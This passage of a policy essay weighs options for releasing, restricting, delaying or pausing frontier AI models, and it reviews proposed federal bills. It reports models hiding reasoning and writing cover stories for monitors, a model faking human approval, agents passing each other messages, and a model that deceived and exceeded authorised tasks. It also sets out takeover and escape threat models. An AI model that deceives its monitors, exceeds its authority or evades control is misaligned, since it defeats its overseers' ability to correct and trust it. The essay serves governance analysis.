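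| Release with a capped inference budget | Misuse that needs one very large run | Leaves cheap misuse, and secrecy about what the model can do on larger budgets |
| Access for chosen partners | Misuse by the general public; some of the secrecy | Adds theft or misuse by partners' staff; leaves a gap between partners and everyone else |
| Internal use only | Misuse by customers and partners | Leaves the other hazards; worsens secrecy |
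| Storage without use | Almost everything that requires running the model | Leaves theft of the weights |
| An end to training | Hazards from stronger successors | Leaves existing models and whatever rivals build |

A cap on inference spending works only against some kinds of misuse. Suppose each $10 try at finding a software flaw has an independent 2% chance of success, and the company limits each customer to $100 a month. One customer has about an 18% chance of finding a flaw in a month, but ten who pool their accounts have about an 87% chance. The cap is more useful when a task needs one long run, because ten short runs may not achieve the same result. A cap set in dollars also loosens over time as inference gets cheaper.

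In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal-only model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to sell. Customers never use Model 2, but if Anthropic trains later models on data from Model 2, a flaw could still reach customers through a product. A company that keeps a model internal to protect the public should therefore check what that model contributes to the ones it will sell.

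Storing a model means switching it off and keeping the weights so that staff can study it later, for example after an incident. But a stored model is easy to restart when a deadline approaches, so someone outside the product team should control whether it is restarted. Deleting the weights would also end the risk of theft, but the company would lose evidence it might need.

### What a delay can achieve

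Holding a model back prevents misuse by the public even if its refusals and monitors would have failed. A delay is also easier to reverse than a release, because by the time a company withdraws a model, customers may have used it to find flaws in other people's software or trained their own models on its answers.

Defenders can use the delay to fix things. Suppose a model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the companies with early access fix 800 of them before release. If three-quarters of the affected computers have installed the fixes by then, the remaining exposure is

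0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4

or 40% of what it would have been. If nobody has installed the fixes yet, the exposure hasn't fallen at all. It may even have grown, because attackers can study a fix to learn about the flaw. A company that delays release for the sake of defence should therefore count installed fixes rather than written ones.

The delay helps defenders only until someone else offers a similar model. If a rival releases one after two months, defenders get only those two months, even if the first company waits longer.

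### Why an earlier release might be safer

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, has published the most developed argument against delaying public release. Its essay *Beware delaying public deployment* (AI Futures Notes, around June 2026) is mainly about the dangers that an AI will take over to pursue its own goals or help a few people seize power.

One argument for overseeing models before release is that safety checks applied only at release come after the most important step, when a company uses a model internally to build a more capable successor. The first model can shape its successor's goals, and by the time the company considers releasing a model that could take over, it may be too late to change those goals. The company may not notice the problem, because such a model could behave well in tests. Competition and the model's usefulness would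 also push the company to release it, and the model might manipulate the decision or escape.

While a company uses a model internally without releasing it, outsiders can't find out what it can do, use it for their own safety research or prepare for its effects. Power also becomes more concentrated in that company. The essay tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. It also suggests that companies release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research, which is the opposite of what companies do now.

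The essay concedes that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, when a model is the first to pose a real risk of catastrophe. According to the essay, the effect of delay is unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful in the longer run, partly because a sudden jump in public capabilities would catch society unprepared. The essay also argues that the biggest drawback of release may be that rivals use the model to speed up their own AI research. Companies could try to block that use, as Anthropic has begun to do.

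Biological weapons are probably harder to defend against than hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much. A company might therefore release a model that refuses those questions but still helps people secure their software.

The claim about takeover is conjecture, and the incidents of 2026 were far less serious than that. But the point about timing also applies to more ordinary faults. If a model reviews training code badly, checks made when its successor is released may come too late to find the errors it missed. Use outside the company also produces evidence that the company can't easily produce alone. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used it for weeks.

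It is less certain that outsiders would make good use of earlier access. Some would test the model and fix software, but others would just build products with it. A company could get part of the benefit by letting many more of its own staff use the model under monitoring. When Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, it found problems that its one-day review had missed. Wider internal use wouldn't help society prepare, though.

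### The argument for stopping

Some people at AI companies think that neither releasing a model nor holding it back is good enough, because internal use has its own dangers. Every option that involves running the model relies on tests and monitors. If the model can fool them, the company can no longer tell whether its safeguards work. An unnamed researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Her sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

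Storing a model that is too dangerous to use anywhere would prevent most of the harm, but the company would already have trained it. Training isn't necessarily safe either, as OpenAI agents showed in May when they began leaving each other messages. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that such a model might be too dangerous to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

The usual argument against stopping is that if only the most careful company stops, a less careful one may take the lead. Marks, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" rivals. The company that stops also loses the chance to study stronger models, while its existing models remain as dangerous as before.

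This objection is strong against one company stopping forever, but weaker against a short pause. A company that is six months ahead can pause for two months and still lead, provided its rivals don't speed up. Tying the pause to a particular missing safeguard, such as a monitor that works in long sessions, also makes it easier to agree on when the pause should end. OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security.

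An agreement between companies would address the competition problem more directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly praised a proposal by the company's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic took a different view in August, seeing no need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. That condition matters because outsiders could not check most of the safeguards.

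### What staff were debating in November

On 24 November, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, but others weren't convinced and wanted companies to stop training new models.

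*Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists three options that staff were discussing: keeping future frontier models for internal use, offering narrower products with limited outside access, and stopping the training of more powerful models. Neither company had announced plans to adopt any of them. Narrower products might let customers use a strong model for science or office work without general access to it. This would make some kinds of misuse harder, but outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the underlying model can do.

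OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of models. It added that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". In their replies, neither company denied that employees were worried or named a test result that would lead it to stop development or internal use.

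Mills had more than two dozen sources, so he is unlikely to have relied on a few disgruntled employees. But readers can't tell how many of the sources worked at each company, how many had tested the models themselves, or what share of the staff "many" refers to. Some of the people who described the debate were outside the companies. Mills also doesn't name the models or give the tests and failure rates, so the story is much better evidence of a serious dispute than of how dangerous a particular model is. Faisal's article summarises the story without independently confirming it.

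In September, three Anthropic researchers publicly warned that AI could destroy humanity this decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). One of them, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with Coxon about the danger. But he also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). A person can therefore fear what AI will do in the next few years and still consider today's model safe enough to use.

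A board that hears of such a dispute can privately ask every employee who has tested the model whether they would release it and whether they would keep using it internally. It doesn't need to work out who talked to a reporter. If most would keep using the model internally but not release it, the board should ask what makes internal use safer.

### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected cybersecurity partners because it expected that general access to a model so good at finding software flaws would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

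Partner access suited this problem well because the danger came largely from who might use the model, and the companies that maintain important software could use the same ability to fix flaws. Capping the inference budget instead could have stopped a customer from repeating the $100,000 attack on HAWK, but not from searching for simpler flaws. Training the model to refuse all hacking requests would have hindered defenders as well as attackers.

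The decision did much less to address risks from the model itself. Staff kept using it, even though an early version had tried to fake a person's approval. Giving partners access also did little for outside researchers who study how models behave. The AI Futures Project thinks a limited release like this misses most of the benefits of a public one.

In late June, four months after staff had started using the model, the public still couldn't use it. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because it didn't pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a very high threshold for delaying release. A model could make attacks on hospitals and power companies far more common without threatening the whole world, and it would be reasonable to delay release to prevent that.

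The first few weeks of partner access are therefore easy to defend, but the case for continuing weakened. Partners had fewer new flaws to fix each month, while researchers and smaller companies stayed shut out. Anthropic had said it had no plans for general availability, but that isn't a condition anyone could check. It would have been better to announce a review date and say what evidence would lead to wider access, such as the share of the most serious flaws for which users had installed a fix.

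OpenAI tried a more selective approach with its first Astra model. It slowed the release in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company said it would soon release the model broadly, but would at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. If the limits work, they protect against the same kind of misuse while letting the public use the rest of the model. But other customers would be using the same model and might find a way round its refusals.

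### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

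Limiting access to partners wouldn't have solved this, because a model that deceives its users or exceeds its authority can do so at an honest security company as easily as anywhere else. Capping the budget might have limited how much the model could do in one session, but it wouldn't have fixed the fault. If the tests showed what the reports describe, OpenAI was right not to release the model.

The same test results matter for internal use, where a model often has more permissions than it would have with customers. A risk officer who learns that a model has failed its release tests for deception should immediately stop it from approving code or starting other agents, and check its earlier work. Safety researchers may still need to run it in isolation. The public reports don't show whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary work, so we can't tell how much risk the decision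 removed.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A delay of a month or two is a real setback in this industry, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that alignment tests can stop a launch at OpenAI. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the new model was better behaved or merely better at the tests. If OpenAI had trained it on examples close to the ones that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a higher score would be weak evidence of better behaviour. An assessor should test the new model on tasks that its developers haven't seen, and ask whether the shelved model wrote any of the new model's training data or code.

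The two decisions suggest checking whether a company's safeguards match its reason for holding a model back. If people might misuse the model, the company should concentrate on who has access. If the model itself misbehaves, the company needs to restrict what the model can do everywhere, including on the company's own computers.

### Who can overrule the company

At most companies the chief executive has the final say unless the board intervenes. Neither California nor New York can stop internal use under its frontier AI law. In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can face a fine. Withdrawal and recall are suited to products on the market. Whether the Commission could request them for a purely internal model depends on when a company's own use counts as placing the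 model on the market, which is disputed.

The US government has no dedicated law for intervening in model releases, but it has already done so. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions that it put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable and restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that the controls on Fable may also have delayed its internal use. The government can therefore overrule a company, but without a settled procedure, neither the company nor the public can easily predict when it will do so or what evidence would change its mind.

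*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, but hiring an auditor doesn't give anyone the power to stop a developer.

### The three federal bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The full text of the SAFE AI Act came out as a discussion draft on 2 December. Press releases carried by Targeted News Service show that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

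| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who evaluates models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Government safety standards and a power to block release | Government approval before release | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
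| Reach over a model that is never released | Tests before internal use, required human oversight, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Little through the approval process, because the company never applies | Reports on catastrophic risk from internal use, in the July version |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, and it also covers internal use most clearly. Government evaluators would test a model before a company's staff used it. The regulator's technical centre, CAISI, could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities, or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers apply to development, so a company couldn't avoid them by never selling a model.

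SAFE's ordinary power to block is described in terms of release, but a separate emergency power seems broader. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and doesn't limit it to models on sale. Congress should state that this power covers internal use, so that a company can't argue about the meaning of "deployment" during an emergency.

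The MONITOR bill would have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra if OpenAI had tried to release it. Once OpenAI shelved the model, there would have been no release to approve. The bill would therefore be weaker against a company that would rather keep a dangerous model than against one that wants to sell it.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on information from developers. The stated purpose of the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) includes federal oversight of both development and deployment. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including from internal use, and would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A long violation could therefore cost a developer far more than under the state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

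In a coalition letter in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other signatories asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Of the three bills, SAFE comes closest to this. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, at least 13 times as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. The emergency power would start almost immediately. Congress could also bring forward a simple duty to notify the regulator when a model is first used internally, which takes much less preparation than a programme of government testing.

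None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. The only Republican sponsor among them is on SAFE.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model's "release or use", which could include internal use. But the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

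A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, which is a fair concern when officials have little experience with the technology, but it would work badly for slow harms. If a model had corrupted the training of its successor, the damage might be enormous but not imminent. The FDA can put a drug trial on hold when it has too little information to judge the risk. An AI regulator needs a similar power for at least a short period, because otherwise the company that tests least would be the hardest to stop.

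### What the decision record should contain

A company should write down its reasons before it acts on them, so that the board, an assessor or a regulator can later compare them with what happened. The record should answer these questions:

- Which version of the model does the decision cover, with which safeguards, and up to what inference budget have testers examined it?
- Is the main worry what people might do with the model, what the model might do itself, or both?
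- Why did the company reject the next stricter option and the next looser one?
- If the company is delaying release, what has changed about internal use?
- Who will use the time gained, for what, and how will the company know when they have finished?
- How far ahead of public models is this one, and how soon might a rival release something similar?
- Who disagreed, and what did they write in their own words?
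- Who can overrule the decision, and when did they receive the evidence?
- On what date does the decision expire?

A decision to delay release should have an expiry date, or the delay can continue simply because nobody ends it. For a frontier model, 60 days seems reasonable. If the people responsible don't renew the decision by then, broad internal use should stop, but the model shouldn't go on sale automatically. This gives the company as much reason to review internal use as to review release.

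The company should revisit its decision early after certain events. If a rival releases a similar model, or most users have installed the important fixes, the company gains less by holding back and should consider wider access. It should consider tighter limits if a monitor misses a serious violation, the model shows an ability at a larger budget that earlier tests hadn't predicted, or testers find that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The company should apply those limits to its own staff on the same day, and decide about customers once it understands what happened.

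The company should also reconsider its decision if the model's weights are stolen, though the theft may be a reason to widen access. The thieves can already use the model, so keeping it from trusted defenders would mostly help the thieves. The company should tell the authorities at once and give those defenders the model, or at least a list of the security flaws the model can find.
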